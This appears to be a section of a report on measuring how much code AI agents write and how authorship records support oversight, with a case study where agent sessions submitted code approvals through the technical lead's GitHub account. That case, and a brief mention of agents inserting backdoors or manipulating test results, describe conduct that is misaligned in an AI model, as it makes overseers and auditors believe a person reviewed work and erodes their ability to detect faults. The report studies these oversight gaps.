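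At Bloomberg, an agent that proposes small improvements to code opened 39 pull requests, and the team accepted 32. *Pomona* (2026) reports that 25 of those had no comments or interaction beyond the human review that the company requires. The changes were simple, so the reviewers may well have read all 25 properly, but the records would be the same if they had only glanced at them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers on how they check agents' work, gives some idea of how much goes unrecorded. While 56% inspected the changed lines, only 20% logged or audited what the agent did, and 69% agreed that reading code line by line can't keep up with the amount agents produce.

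If every recorded reviewer was a person who read the code, the share of changes that no person read is at most the share without a recorded review. But some people approve changes without reading them, and an agent may have submitted the approval, so the share of changes with approvals isn't a lower limit on the share that a person read.

### Approvals at Bashi AI

Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, had approvals for every recent change to its main code but couldn't tell who had made many of the decisions. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined all 786 pull requests merged into the company's product between July 21 and October 16, 2026, and compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of agent sessions.

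Manji, the company's technical lead, worked with two software engineers, and all three used agents. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, and others reviewed it, relayed approvals or merged it. None of the agents had its own GitHub account, so Manji's sessions acted through Manji's account.

Explicit markers appeared on 229 of the pull requests. Manji's account had opened another 428 without markers. Manji could check 342 of those against transcripts, and an agent session had opened 330 of them. Counting all 428 brings the number of pull requests associated with agents to 657, or 84% of the total, compared with 29% from markers alone. Another 66 unmarked pull requests came from the engineers' accounts, and some of those may also have involved agents.

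The company required someone other than the author to approve each change. From October 3, all 263 merges into the main code met this rule, excluding routine updates by a bot. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent session submitted through Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried a marker showing that an agent had helped write the code. In these cases, GitHub showed one person checking a colleague's work, although another agent session had submitted the approval.

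In some of those 71 cases, Manji had personally made the decision and a session passed it on. In others, Manji left the decision to a session with instructions to look for faults. Manji kept no record of which cases were which, so nobody can now separate them.

The paper sets out which source establishes each step for a pull request approved and merged through Manji's account.

| Step | What establishes it | What remains unknown |
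|---|---|---|
| Preparing the change | Agent markers, and the opening command in the transcripts | How much an agent wrote |
| Reviewing the code | The agent's own review in the transcripts, and the engineers' survey answers | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | Nothing | Whether Manji or an agent session decided |
| Submitting the approval | GitHub for the account, and the transcripts for the session | Nothing |
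| Carrying out the merge | GitHub for the account, and the transcripts for the session or script | Whose instruction it followed |

Even the steps that Manji could establish depended on transcripts, which Claude Code deletes after about 30 days. GitHub alone would have shown only that Manji's account approved and merged the change. Chung and Hassan had found a similar problem in public projects, where an automated account carried out 54 merges. A person had reviewed 33 of the changes beforehand, but the records don't show who decided to merge the other 21.

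The other 192 merges at Bashi AI had an approval from an engineer's account. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so the number of approvals submitted by agents could be higher than 71. One engineer described using agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to post them, but did not read every line. A person still makes the decision in this process, but a reviewer who checks only an agent's findings can miss problems the agent missed.

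That engineer also approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub stored both as ordinary approvals, which did not record the condition, and both changes were merged before anyone met it.

Manji directed the agents, managed the engineers who answered the survey and chose which incidents to record, and so had a good deal of control over this evidence. The case covers one small team, and the last period lasted only two weeks. The paper reports plainly on its author's own gaps, and a random check of 30 approvals and merges matched to agents' commands found one error. The paper's percentages shouldn't be applied to other companies, but the same ambiguity can arise wherever agents use people's accounts.

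### Checking that the approval and tests came first

An approval is poor evidence that someone reviewed the merged code if the code changed after the approval. Suppose Owen approves the postcode repair at 10:00, the agent adds another commit at 10:05 and Ruth merges at 10:10. The pull request has an approval, but Owen never approved the version Ruth merged.

Manji wrote a check for this that uses GitHub's stored records. For each merged pull request, it does the following:

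1. It identifies the final commit in the pull request before the merge.
2. It looks for an approval of exactly that commit by an account other than the author's. The approval must come before the merge, be that reviewer's latest review and not have been withdrawn.
3. It finds the latest run of the required tests on that commit that started before the merge. The run must also have finished before the merge, with a pass.
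4. It passes the pull request only if both the approval and the tests meet these conditions.

A test that finishes at 10:12 can't justify a merge at 10:10, even if it passes. The exact version approved also matters. In the last three weeks of the study, later commits cancelled approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests, or about a quarter. All but one of the 84 were approved again on the final version before the merge.

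All 263 merges into the main code from October 3 onward met the company's approval rule. The company had not enforced the rule consistently before then, and many earlier merges did not meet it.

Running the check on all 786 pull requests takes about a thousand requests to GitHub, so a company could repeat it every week. It doesn't rely on GitHub's own enforcement, so it can find merges where enforcement was missing. But the check compares accounts, versions and times, and can't tell whether a person was using the account, so the 71 merges that agent sessions approved also passed.

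### What an approval proves to an auditor

The distinction mattered in practice for Bashi AI, which was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. In this type of audit, an outside firm examines a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality, and customers often ask to see the result. One criterion, CC8.1, is that the company authorises, tests, approves and carries out changes in a controlled way.

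CC8.1 doesn't require two people to look at each change, but Bashi AI chose to offer an approval by someone other than the author as its evidence. Auditors could then ask who approved a change, whether the approved version was the one merged, whether the tests passed before the merge, and who merged it. GitHub has a field for each answer. The fields are good evidence about the version and the tests, but they identify the approver and merger only by account, and an auditor would naturally take each account to mean a person.

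By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product, so an auditor might well sample them. Manji expects an auditor would read the approvals on these changes as the technical lead's own, and proposes telling the auditor that agents submitted the approvals. No auditor has assessed the evidence yet, so it isn't known whether one would accept them with that explanation.

Review by an agent could be a legitimate control if the company described it as agent review and a person with authority had agreed to it. An auditor could then test how well the agent reviews code. But at Bashi AI, the approvals appeared to record a second person's judgement, and the company can't show that they did.

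Giving agents their own accounts would solve part of the problem, but on GitHub the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. Manji therefore suggests requiring approval from someone on a list that contains only people. Agents could still comment and merge, but their approvals would not satisfy the rule. This works only if agents can't use the accounts of the people on the list. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account.

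### Five facts to record for each change

A record that is meant to show human review needs to keep five facts apart. For the postcode repair, the shop could write:

| Fact | Where it usually comes from | Entry for the postcode repair |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the change | A marker or session log | The coding agent wrote every line, at Ruth's request |
| Who examined it | Reviews and comments, if there are any | The review agent, then Owen |
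| What they examined | The version named in the approval, which doesn't show how much of it anyone read | Both read the final version. Owen also tried six postcodes but no telephone numbers |
| Who decided to accept it | Usually nothing | Owen, without conditions |
| Whose account entered the approval, and who or what was using it | GitHub for the account, and session logs for any agent using it | Owen's account, used by Owen |

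Including Ruth's request lets readers treat her as either the author or a possible reviewer. If she had also read the change, her name would appear in the second row, and readers could decide whether her reading counts as independent review.

The entry for what people examined should be specific, because "reviewed" could mean anything from reading every line to checking that the tests passed. The two engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values. An entry such as "tried six postcodes" records that kind of test, and another person can repeat it.

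Agents can fill in much of this record, including which session wrote the code and which tests ran, but they shouldn't be able to fill in who made the decision. If an agent can write "Owen approved this" from Owen's account, the entry is only the agent's claim. Owen has to confirm the approval through a login that no agent can use.

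## Why most organisations cannot report the figure

Few organisations keep a record as full as the one for the postcode repair, and many probably couldn't state their agent-authored share at all. No one appears to have published a survey on whether organisations can report the share, so the claim that most can't is an inference from surveys on related questions, such as whether managers know which AI tools their staff use.

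### What surveys have asked

LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (2026) comes closest to testing whether most organisations are unable to report the figure. LeadDev, which publishes for software engineers and their managers, asked 400 engineers how much of their organisation's new code was created at least partly with an AI tool. Of "those who could answer the question", 52% put this AI-assisted share at no more than 25%, and 4% put it above 75%. LeadDev doesn't report how many couldn't answer. Its survey partner Harness, which sells software for releasing code, gives the number surveyed as 500 in *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026), but this doesn't show that the other 100 couldn't answer.

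AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that 21.1% of 750 leaders in healthcare, finance and government said they didn't know whether people were using unapproved tools to create AI agents. For unapproved generative AI tools in general, the figure was 17.6%, up from 6.3% a year earlier. AvePoint, which sells data-governance software, commissioned the survey from Osterman Research. Managers seem to be losing track of AI use, but only a minority gave this answer to either question. A leader can also know that an unapproved agent exists without knowing how much work it finished.

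*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) found that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. Aembit, which sells access controls for software and agents, paid for the survey. According to Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026), respondents said they could not "very clearly" distinguish the two, so the 68% may include organisations that can tell them apart fairly well. The question was also about activity in company systems rather than finished work.

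*AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* (Dayanand) reports an even higher figure from a Harris Poll for Dataiku, which sells AI software. Almost 95% of chief data officers said they couldn't trace agents' decisions from start to finish for a regulator. Tracing decisions is a much stricter test, because a company can count the pull requests an agent wrote without being able to explain the agent's decisions.

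BCG's *State of GenAI across SDLC* (2025) surveyed about 500 technology chiefs at companies with more than 50 engineers in November 2025 on how they used and measured AI. Fewer than half could confidently quantify AI's impact. About a quarter relied on dashboards built in-house, and fewer than 10% used software that automatically records developers' activity, though more companies have probably bought such software since. BCG is a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

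Given these surveys, most organisations probably can't calculate the share from their records. They can still estimate it by asking developers, as DX does.

### Why managers' estimates are less reliable

Asking managers can produce a precise number that is very hard to believe. On average, AvePoint's respondents said that generative AI had created 35.5% of their organisation's data. They also said their data had grown by 31.8% in the past year, so that year's new data makes up only about 24% of the total (31.8 ÷ 131.8). If data grew at the same rate the year before, then to reach 35.5%, AI must have created all of the latest year's new data and more than half of the previous year's. The numbers are possible, because AI can also rewrite old files, but they look like guesses.

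Cycode, which sells security software, got a similar result for code. According to BetaNews' *81 percent of security teams lack visibility into AI coding*, 81% lacked visibility into AI use, yet 30% said AI now wrote most of their organisation's code. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least 11% said AI wrote most of the code despite lacking visibility into its use.

Senior people also tend to be more confident that they can see how AI is used. Larridin's *State of Enterprise AI 2026* (2026) covers 364 leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Among executives, 92.4% claimed "full visibility" into AI use, compared with 76.3% of directors, who work closer to the teams. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 90% of executives were confident they could see which AI tools their organisation used, while 52% of employees admitted using AI tools without approval. Larridin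 sells AI measurement and Okta sells identity software, so both benefit if customers doubt that their executives are right. Even so, the developers who did the work are better people to ask than executives.

### A pilot that measured 65%

Jonathan Barazany, who leads AI at the payments company Nayax, describes a simple count in *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code (And Why Lines Don't Matter)* (2026). Between 30 and 40 engineers piloted Claude Code. Scripts checked their commits on GitLab, a service similar to GitHub, and found Claude's co-author trailer on 65% of them.

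Barazany had rejected the tool's own count of accepted lines, which automatically includes everything an agent writes while working by itself.

Barazany thought the real share was closer to 80%. Some engineers had made their commits by hand, which left out the trailer, but told Barazany afterwards that Claude Code had written every line. If 80% is right, Claude wrote 43% of the unmarked commits (15 of the 35 percentage points), and counting trailers alone missed nearly a fifth of Claude's commits. This correction depends on what the engineers remembered.

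The pilot had one coding agent, one code host and a known list of people, whom Barazany could ask about the gaps. Barazany was preparing to extend it to more than 300 engineers and expected the method to work for thousands. The scripts would run at that size, but asking people about every gap would be much harder.

### Where a company-wide count stops

Suppose the shop has grown to 60 developers, a support desk and a finance team. On October 1, the directors ask Ruth what share of the work finished since July came from agents.

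Ruth first needs a unit to count, because the developers count merged changes, the support desk counts conversations and the finance team counts reports. It may also be unclear whether measuring this is her job. In Larridin's survey, 58.2% blamed unclear or divided responsibility for their difficulty in measuring AI's impact, and only 15% blamed inadequate data systems. Ruth starts with the 900 changes the developers merged, 300 each month.

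The developers use three coding tools (Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot), close to the average of 2.8 per company reported by BCG. Each tool's dashboard leaves out work done with the others and has its own rule for edited lines, so Ruth can't combine their percentages. According to an opinion article in The Next Web (2026), engineering leaders have plenty of dashboards showing adoption and seat use but can't trace AI-written code from its creation to the live product.

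Account names don't help much in identifying agents' work, because some agents use developers' own accounts, as they did at Bashi AI. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that, in the survey Aembit paid for, 31% of organisations let agents use a person's identity, 43% use shared accounts and 36% give an agent its own identity. Many use several of these methods, and 12% weren't sure what they used.

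Ruth then searches for trailers and finds them on 270 changes, though a broader search might find more. The analyst firm RedMonk looked for two kinds of AI label on commits to 15 large open-source projects in the first half of 2026, and found them on fewer than 1%. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked for four kinds and found them on 4.13% in the same months. It covered 5,682 projects, so some of the difference may come from the choice of projects. Squash merges at the shop have also removed some trailers, so no search can find them now.

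Session logs could fill some of the gaps, but Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days. If the shop's other tools are set to do the same, Ruth has only September's logs. They show that 75 of that month's 210 unmarked changes were written mainly by agents. The developers of another 80 remember writing them without an agent. Nobody is sure about the remaining 55, some of which may have come from unapproved tools on personal accounts. By October, the developers can't remember how they made most of the unmarked changes from July and August.

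| Month | Mainly agent-written | Mainly human-written | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 90 | 0 | 210 | 300 |
| August | 90 | 0 | 210 | 300 |
| September | 165 | 80 | 55 | 300 |
| Quarter | 345 | 80 | 475 | 900 |

Even if an agent mainly wrote every change that has a trailer, the agents' share for the quarter could be from 38% to 91%. For September alone, the range is 55% to 73%. Ruth could have had a range that narrow for the whole quarter by checking the logs and asking the developers every month.

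Counting the unknown changes as human-written to shrink the range would be a mistake. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* has a group labelled "Non/No-Data (shadow AI)", which appears to combine people who don't use AI with people whose use DX can't see. This group reported saving an average of 3.34 hours a week with AI, close to the 3.63 hours reported by monthly users.

The other departments have less evidence. The support desk doesn't record which replies a clerk copied from an AI assistant. The finance team keeps only the final PDF of each report, so Ruth has no earlier version to compare it with. She can give the directors a very wide range for code, but no estimate for the other departments' work.

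### Reasons to overstate or hide agents' work

Targets for AI use can raise the reported share. According to internal documents that Jacobs describes, Meta's goal for late 2025 was for 55% of code changes in certain groups to be agent-assisted. For the first half of 2026, Meta expected 65% of engineers on some teams to use AI to write more than 75% of their committed code. Google has tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases.

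An engineer can meet a target like Meta's without reporting anything false. Someone who commits 1,000 lines, 700 of them written by AI, is at 70%. If they ask an agent for another 250 lines of tests, the share rises to 76% (950 of 1,250), but they have still written 300 lines by hand. No public figures show how often this happens at Meta.

Pressure can also be less formal. According to Larridin's report, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded "Are you insane?" when he heard that some managers were telling their teams to use AI less.

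Companies that sell coding agents also benefit from high figures. LeadDev reports that Claude Code's Boris Cherny put the AI-generated share of code across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%", and notes that such a figure is good marketing for the product. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune the figure was 70–90%. Sellers of monitoring software benefit when customers think they can't see what agents do. Several of the surveys above come from these sellers, so they may overstate the problem.

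Some people have reasons to hide agents' work. An employee who labels work done with an unapproved tool admits to using it. Even where AI is allowed, people may hide its use to avoid stigma. In the dispute over the open-source media player, more than 240 people endorsed a comment that the contributor's code was probably AI-generated, a reaction that would probably discourage others from disclosing an agent's help.

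Client contracts could have a similar effect. If a contract bars AI-written code, a commit trailer crediting an AI agent would be evidence of a breach. It's difficult to know how common this is, because suppliers who break such terms are unlikely to say so in a survey.

People who expect AI to lead to job cuts have an obvious reason to hide that an agent does most of their job. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce employment at their organisation over the next year, up from 32% in the previous survey. The share who now reported that cuts had happened was only about half of that earlier 32%. The survey doesn't show that people who expect cuts hide how much of their work agents do.

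There is no reason to expect overstatement and concealment to cancel out. A team with a usage target may overstate its AI use while a team with a strict client understates its own, so even a comparison between two teams in the same company could be wrong.

### Privacy, cost and measuring results instead

Many developers object to closer recording because managers could use the data against them. Harness surveyed 700 developers and other engineering professionals at large companies, according to CIO Dive. CIO&Leader's *Harness Report Reveals AI Has Outpaced How Engineering Organizations Measure Developer Productivity* reports that 54% feared individual performance evaluations based on AI data and 46% were concerned about privacy or surveillance. Among managers, 15% had no concerns about such evaluations, compared with 4% of the people they manage.

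These are reasonable concerns when some dashboards already rank individuals. But the agent-authored share is a figure for the whole organisation, so nobody needs to score each developer. In the same survey, 55% wanted data used for improving the work to be kept separate from performance evaluation. The shop could do this by having someone outside the developers' line of management collect the answers and delete the names once the total is ready. It shouldn't publish separate figures for teams of two or three people, since colleagues could work out who said what.

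Cost is a fair objection to recording every line. An organisation would have to install software on every developer's computer, keep it working as the agents change and pay to store the records. That may be worthwhile for a company that often needs to trace faults, but a sample is enough for a quarterly percentage.

Some managers would rather ignore authorship and measure results, such as how quickly the team delivers changes and how often those changes fail. Results are a better guide to whether the tools are worth their price, but many organisations don't measure them well either. In LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026), only 31% of 591 engineering leaders measured productivity gains. LeadDev also cites a survey by Multitudes, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, in which 75% of more than 700 engineering professionals struggled to measure AI's impact.

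An organisation that measures results still needs to know who wrote what. Suppose 27 of the shop's 900 changes fail, a rate of 3%. If agents wrote half of the changes and 20 of the failed ones, their failure rate is 4.4% and people's is 1.6%. Without authorship records, the shop sees only the 3% and can't tell that agents' changes fail nearly three times as often as people's.

### What organisations with a figure have in common

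Anthropic and the Nayax pilot both had a large body of code they could search in one place, and someone had chosen a unit of measurement and a way to identify AI's work. Anthropic also makes the agent its engineers use, so it can compare the agent's output with the merged code.

Google also makes most of the AI that its engineers use, though Jacobs reports that some Google DeepMind teams have used Claude Code. But Google and Snap have each announced a percentage without publishing the method behind it. An organisation that can't give a number may have a stricter standard for what counts as a valid figure.

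### A sampled audit

An ordinary organisation can estimate the share without buying anything. The shop needs a list of merged changes, which it already has, and a written rule. It could count a change as agent-authored if an agent wrote at least 80% of the added lines in the merged version, leaving out auto-generated files. Then, every week, someone would:

1. Pick 15 of that week's merged changes at random.
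2. Ask each developer which tools they used and roughly how much they wrote or rewrote by hand.
3. Apply the rule and classify each change as agent-authored, not agent-authored or unknown.
4. Compare a few of the answers with trailers and session logs before the logs disappear.

Developers should be able to answer "an agent, but I'd rather not name it". Otherwise, anyone who used an unapproved tool would have a reason to claim they wrote the change themselves.

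At ten minutes per change, this takes two and a half hours a week. After 13 weeks, the shop has a sample of 195 changes.

| Result | Changes in the sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-authored | 94 | 48% |
| Not agent-authored | 72 | 37% |
| Unknown | 29 | 15% |

Agents wrote between 48% and 63% of the sampled changes, depending on how many of the unknown changes were theirs. A different random sample could easily have given slightly different results, so each end of that range has a margin of error of about six points, after adjusting for the sample covering more than a fifth of the 900 changes. The shop can therefore be fairly confident that agents wrote between 42% and 69% of all 900.

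Doubling the sample to 390 changes would reduce the sampling error to just under four points, but the authorship of 15% of them would probably still be unknown, so the full range would shrink only from 27 points to about 22. Finding out who wrote 20 of the 29 unknown changes in the current sample would shrink it to about 17 and take far less work.

The checks in step 4 can reveal whether developers are giving false answers. If the logs show that two of 20 developers who said they used no agent did use one, about seven of the 72 changes in the second row may be agent-authored, which would raise the lower figure from 48% to 52%. Twenty checks are too few for an exact correction, but they would probably reveal a serious problem.

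The support desk could use the same method with its own rule. The finance team produces so few reports that it could record how it made each one.

The shop could publish the result like this: "Agents wrote between 48% and 63% of the 900 changes we merged from July to September, with a sampling error of about six points. We count a change as written by an agent if an agent wrote at least 80% of its added lines. The estimate comes from a random sample of 195 changes, and we couldn't establish who wrote 29 of them." If the shop uses the same rule and sample size next quarter, and the share with unknown authorship stays about the same, a difference of more than ten points between the quarters is probably real.

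## What oversight needs from authorship records

The shop's sampled audit gives the directors a rough estimate of how much of the quarter's completed work AI agents wrote, but they can't use it to find faulty changes or to judge whether reviewers are catching mistakes. Oversight includes both tasks, and a common argument for recording authorship is that oversight depends on it.

Only some kinds of oversight require an organisation to know how often its agents' work goes wrong. When it does need to know this, it usually has to separate agents' work from people's and record authorship when the work is done, because finished work rarely shows who produced it. A sample can often replace a complete record. It is therefore too strong to say that an organisation without authorship records can't oversee its agents.

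### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight for companies that use AI to develop AI, but its definitions also fit the shop. Someone has oversight of a process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want, for instance by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between demand and the oversight people actually achieve.

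Suppose the shop's changes need 50 hours of careful review a month. The reviewers have 40 hours available but spend only 30, because a product launch takes up the rest. That leaves 20 hours of review undone, even though capacity is only 10 hours short. Hiring another reviewer won't close the gap if that person also works on the launch.

People disagree about how much review is enough, since more of it costs money and slows the work down. Chan and colleagues avoid this dispute by looking at changes in demand rather than its absolute level.

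Agents can widen or narrow the gap. They free people's time for checking, and their logs can make the work easier to audit. A company can also monitor an agent continuously, which few employees would accept for themselves. But agents produce more work to check per hour, and people who stop writing code can lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

### Measuring defects by level of review

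One of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose measures the gap directly. A company takes a random sample of AI-generated outputs, such as pull requests or analyses of experiments. For each output, it records whether a person reviewed it, the type of review and how much AI helped with that review. It also records any defects, how severe they were and whether they were found during review, before release or afterwards. The company then reports the proportion of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find.

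If defects become more frequent, the gap has probably grown. If the level of review has stayed the same, the work probably needs more oversight than it used to.

Suppose the shop merges 1,000 changes, of which 600 are agent-authored, and later finds defects in 24 of those 600.

| Human review before the merge | Agent-authored changes | Defective | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 200 | 14 | 7% |
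| Approved without comment | 250 | 8 | 3.2% |
| Tested by a person | 150 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Total | 600 | 24 | 4% |

People choose which changes to test, so the shop's table does not show that testing prevents four defects in five. In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, people skipped review much more often for agents' tests than for agents' bug fixes, while the share of people's own pull requests merged without review stayed between 8% and 14% for every type of change. The rows of the shop's table could therefore contain quite different kinds of work. If the developers skip review mainly for simple changes, review helps more than the table suggests.

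The metric applies only to AI-generated work, so the company has to know which work AI generated. Chan and colleagues point out that many outputs will be partly human and partly AI, and that companies may need to build systems to track which portions came from AI. They give Cursor's proposed labelling standard as an example. Of the metrics they recommend for tracking oversight, they rank this one as taking companies the most effort.

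Defining a defect can also be difficult. It is fairly straightforward for code, but reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and some faults are discovered only long after publication.

### What missing labels do to the comparison

The shop can learn more by comparing agents' defect rate with people's. Suppose people wrote the other 400 changes, and 6 of those were defective, or 1.5%. The rate for agents is 2.5 percentage points higher.

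Now suppose 200 of the agents' changes have no label, so the shop counts them as human. If those changes contain 8 defects, their proportional share, the apparent human defect rate becomes 14 in 600, or 2.3%, and the difference shrinks to 1.7 points.

| Records | Apparent agent rate | Apparent human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 24 of 600 (4%) | 6 of 400 (1.5%) | 2.5 points |
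| 200 labels missing, with 8 defects | 16 of 400 (4%) | 14 of 600 (2.3%) | 1.7 points |
| 200 labels missing, with 2 defects | 22 of 400 (5.5%) | 8 of 600 (1.3%) | 4.2 points |

When labels go missing at random, the shrinkage follows a simple rule:

apparent difference = true difference × fraction of "human" changes that people really wrote

In the second row, people wrote 400 of the 600 apparently human changes, so the shop sees only two thirds of the true difference, 1.7 points instead of 2.5, which can change the conclusion. With complete records, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the 2.5-point difference is probably not due to chance. With the labels missing, the margin is about 2.3 points, so the shop can't rule out that agents and people do equally well.

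The third row shows the opposite error, where the labelled changes look worse than agents' work as a whole. This can happen if developers checked agents' unlabelled changes most closely. The shop can't tell which error it has made unless it finds out who wrote some of the unlabelled changes, for instance by asking the developers about a random 100 of them.

Even with complete records, a higher defect rate in agents' work doesn't prove that agents are worse at the same job, because they may get different tasks. Chan and colleagues also warn that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones, in which case the recorded difference would be too small.

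### Finding everything a faulty model wrote

Suppose the model version that writes address checks with a security flaw produced 90 of the 600 agent-authored changes. If each change takes 20 minutes to inspect, the total inspection time depends on how much the shop recorded.

| What the shop recorded | Changes to inspect | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The model version behind each change | 90 | 30 hours |
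| Only whether an agent wrote it | 600 | 200 hours |
| Nothing about authorship | 1,000 | 333 hours |

A percentage can't replace these records, because knowing that agents wrote 60% of the changes doesn't help anyone find the 90 that the faulty version wrote. The records also have to be complete. If a third of the agents' changes have no label, a search for the faulty version would probably miss about 30 of its changes, and the shop would have no sign that anything was wrong.

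If a flaw always looks much the same, a program can search all the code for it. That would be better than relying on authorship labels, because it would also find the flaw in code that people wrote or copied.

A search like that is much less useful against deliberate sabotage. Another metric from Chan and colleagues counts incidents in which an AI system tries to subvert the company's work, for instance by inserting a backdoor into its software or manipulating test results. The company would record the model, the task, how much autonomy the system had and how the attempt was detected. An agent that hid one weakness may have hidden others that look nothing like it, so investigators would want to examine everything else it wrote. For that to work, agents shouldn't be able to edit their own authorship records.

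### Deciding what to review first

Authorship labels also help reviewers decide which changes to examine, though perhaps less than expected. If the shop's next 1,000 changes resemble the last, 30 will be defective. A team with time to examine 300 closely would examine about 9 of the defective ones if it chose at random, and about 12 if it chose only agent-authored changes.

The part of the product that a change affects may be a better guide for reviewers than who wrote the change. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 changes touch the payment code and contain 10 of the 30 defects. Reviewing those 100 and a random 200 of the others would cover about 14 defects. The benefit is larger than that count because a mistake in the payment code does more harm than a mistake in a test. The shop could use both kinds of information and start with agents' changes to the payment code, but if it could have only one,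 it should choose where the change was made.

### Noticing when work outgrows its reviewers

The best evidence on review capacity comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms. Its data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams. The data covered about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, task records and calendar entries.

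Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms adopting agents at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in January and its average review time rises from 7 days to 10 by the spring. Over the same months, the average at a firm that hasn't adopted them yet rises from 7 days to 7.5. The estimated effect of agents is the difference between the two increases, or 2.5 days.

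The method assumes that the two firms would have followed similar paths if neither had adopted agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. A firm that reorganised its review process in the same month it adopted agents would still distort the result.

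After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The number of tasks and larger projects that firms completed showed no statistically significant increase, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%.

The extra code appears to have piled up in review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time to review and merge a pull request rose by 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the share of pull requests in which reviewers required changes nearly doubled.

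Together, the increases imply a much longer queue. The number of pull requests waiting is roughly the number that arrive each day multiplied by the days each one waits. A firm that used to open 100 a day would have had about 703 waiting. With 23% more arriving and each waiting 10.48 days, it would have about 1,289, an increase of 83%.

The share of staff who reviewed code rose by 14%. Total employment didn't change significantly, so each reviewer probably received only about 8% more pull requests (1.23 ÷ 1.14). Most of the delay therefore seems to come from the additional work on each pull request, not from the number of pull requests. AI had taken over only part of that work. By March 2026, 80% of the firms used AI tools for review, but UA.News reports that AI agents left only 23.3% of the comments.

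Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that gains shrink between writing code and releasing it, which they attribute to human bottlenecks. Their data covered more than 500,000 GitHub developers, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, the ratio of AI to human effort would rise by only about 2.5%. If that is right, AI can't easily replace the people who do the remaining steps.

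A longer review queue doesn't necessarily mean a larger oversight gap. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers asked for more corrections and wrote more comments, so they may have kept up their standards by letting work wait longer. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, and the share of pull requests with any human review fell. An organisation that tracks only waiting times could miss a drop like this, because approving changes without reading them keeps the queue short.

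That company had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer, and the number it tracked didn't show that review was declining. Its defect figures weren't much help either. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, but the estimated number of reversals per developer rose by 40% because each developer was producing so many more pull requests. The defect rate can therefore fall while the amount of repair work grows. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and monitoring which code people no longer look at.

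None of these warning signs requires an authorship record. Chen and Stratton needed to know when each firm adopted agents, but not who wrote any particular pull request. The shop could spot the same trouble by counting its changes, its reviewers and the days each change waits.

### Can an organisation oversee agents without provenance?

Some people would rather review every change to the same standard, whoever or whatever wrote it. Linus Torvalds takes roughly this view for the Linux kernel. Reviewing this way catches people's mistakes as well as agents', and it gives nobody a reason to hide that they used an agent. It is hard to find a better rule for deciding whether to accept a single change.

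But the same review may not work equally well on both kinds of work. If 4% and 1.5% were the defect rates after identical reviews, the overall rate of 3% would hide the difference, and the shop would have no reason to look for the kind of mistake its reviewers miss in agents' code. The shop can keep the uniform rule and record authorship to check whether the rule works.

The agent-authored share also doesn't measure how much is at stake in the work. A company whose agents write only 5% of its code may have more to worry about than one whose agents write 90%, if the 5% decides refunds and the 90% is nearly all tests.

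To account for the stakes of AI's work, Chan and colleagues suggest surveying staff about important decisions, such as whether to launch a training run or release a model. Staff would say whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the documents or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, and what oversight it received. The answers would be subjective, and some people might play down AI's part to protect their reputations. Still, the shop would learn more from asking staff these questions about its refund rules than from calculating another percentage.

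Labels may also bias the people who see them. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than the same developer's other pull requests of similar size, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. They didn't go through more rounds of review. Reviewers may have been reacting to the label, or the changes may have been harder to understand for reasons other than size.

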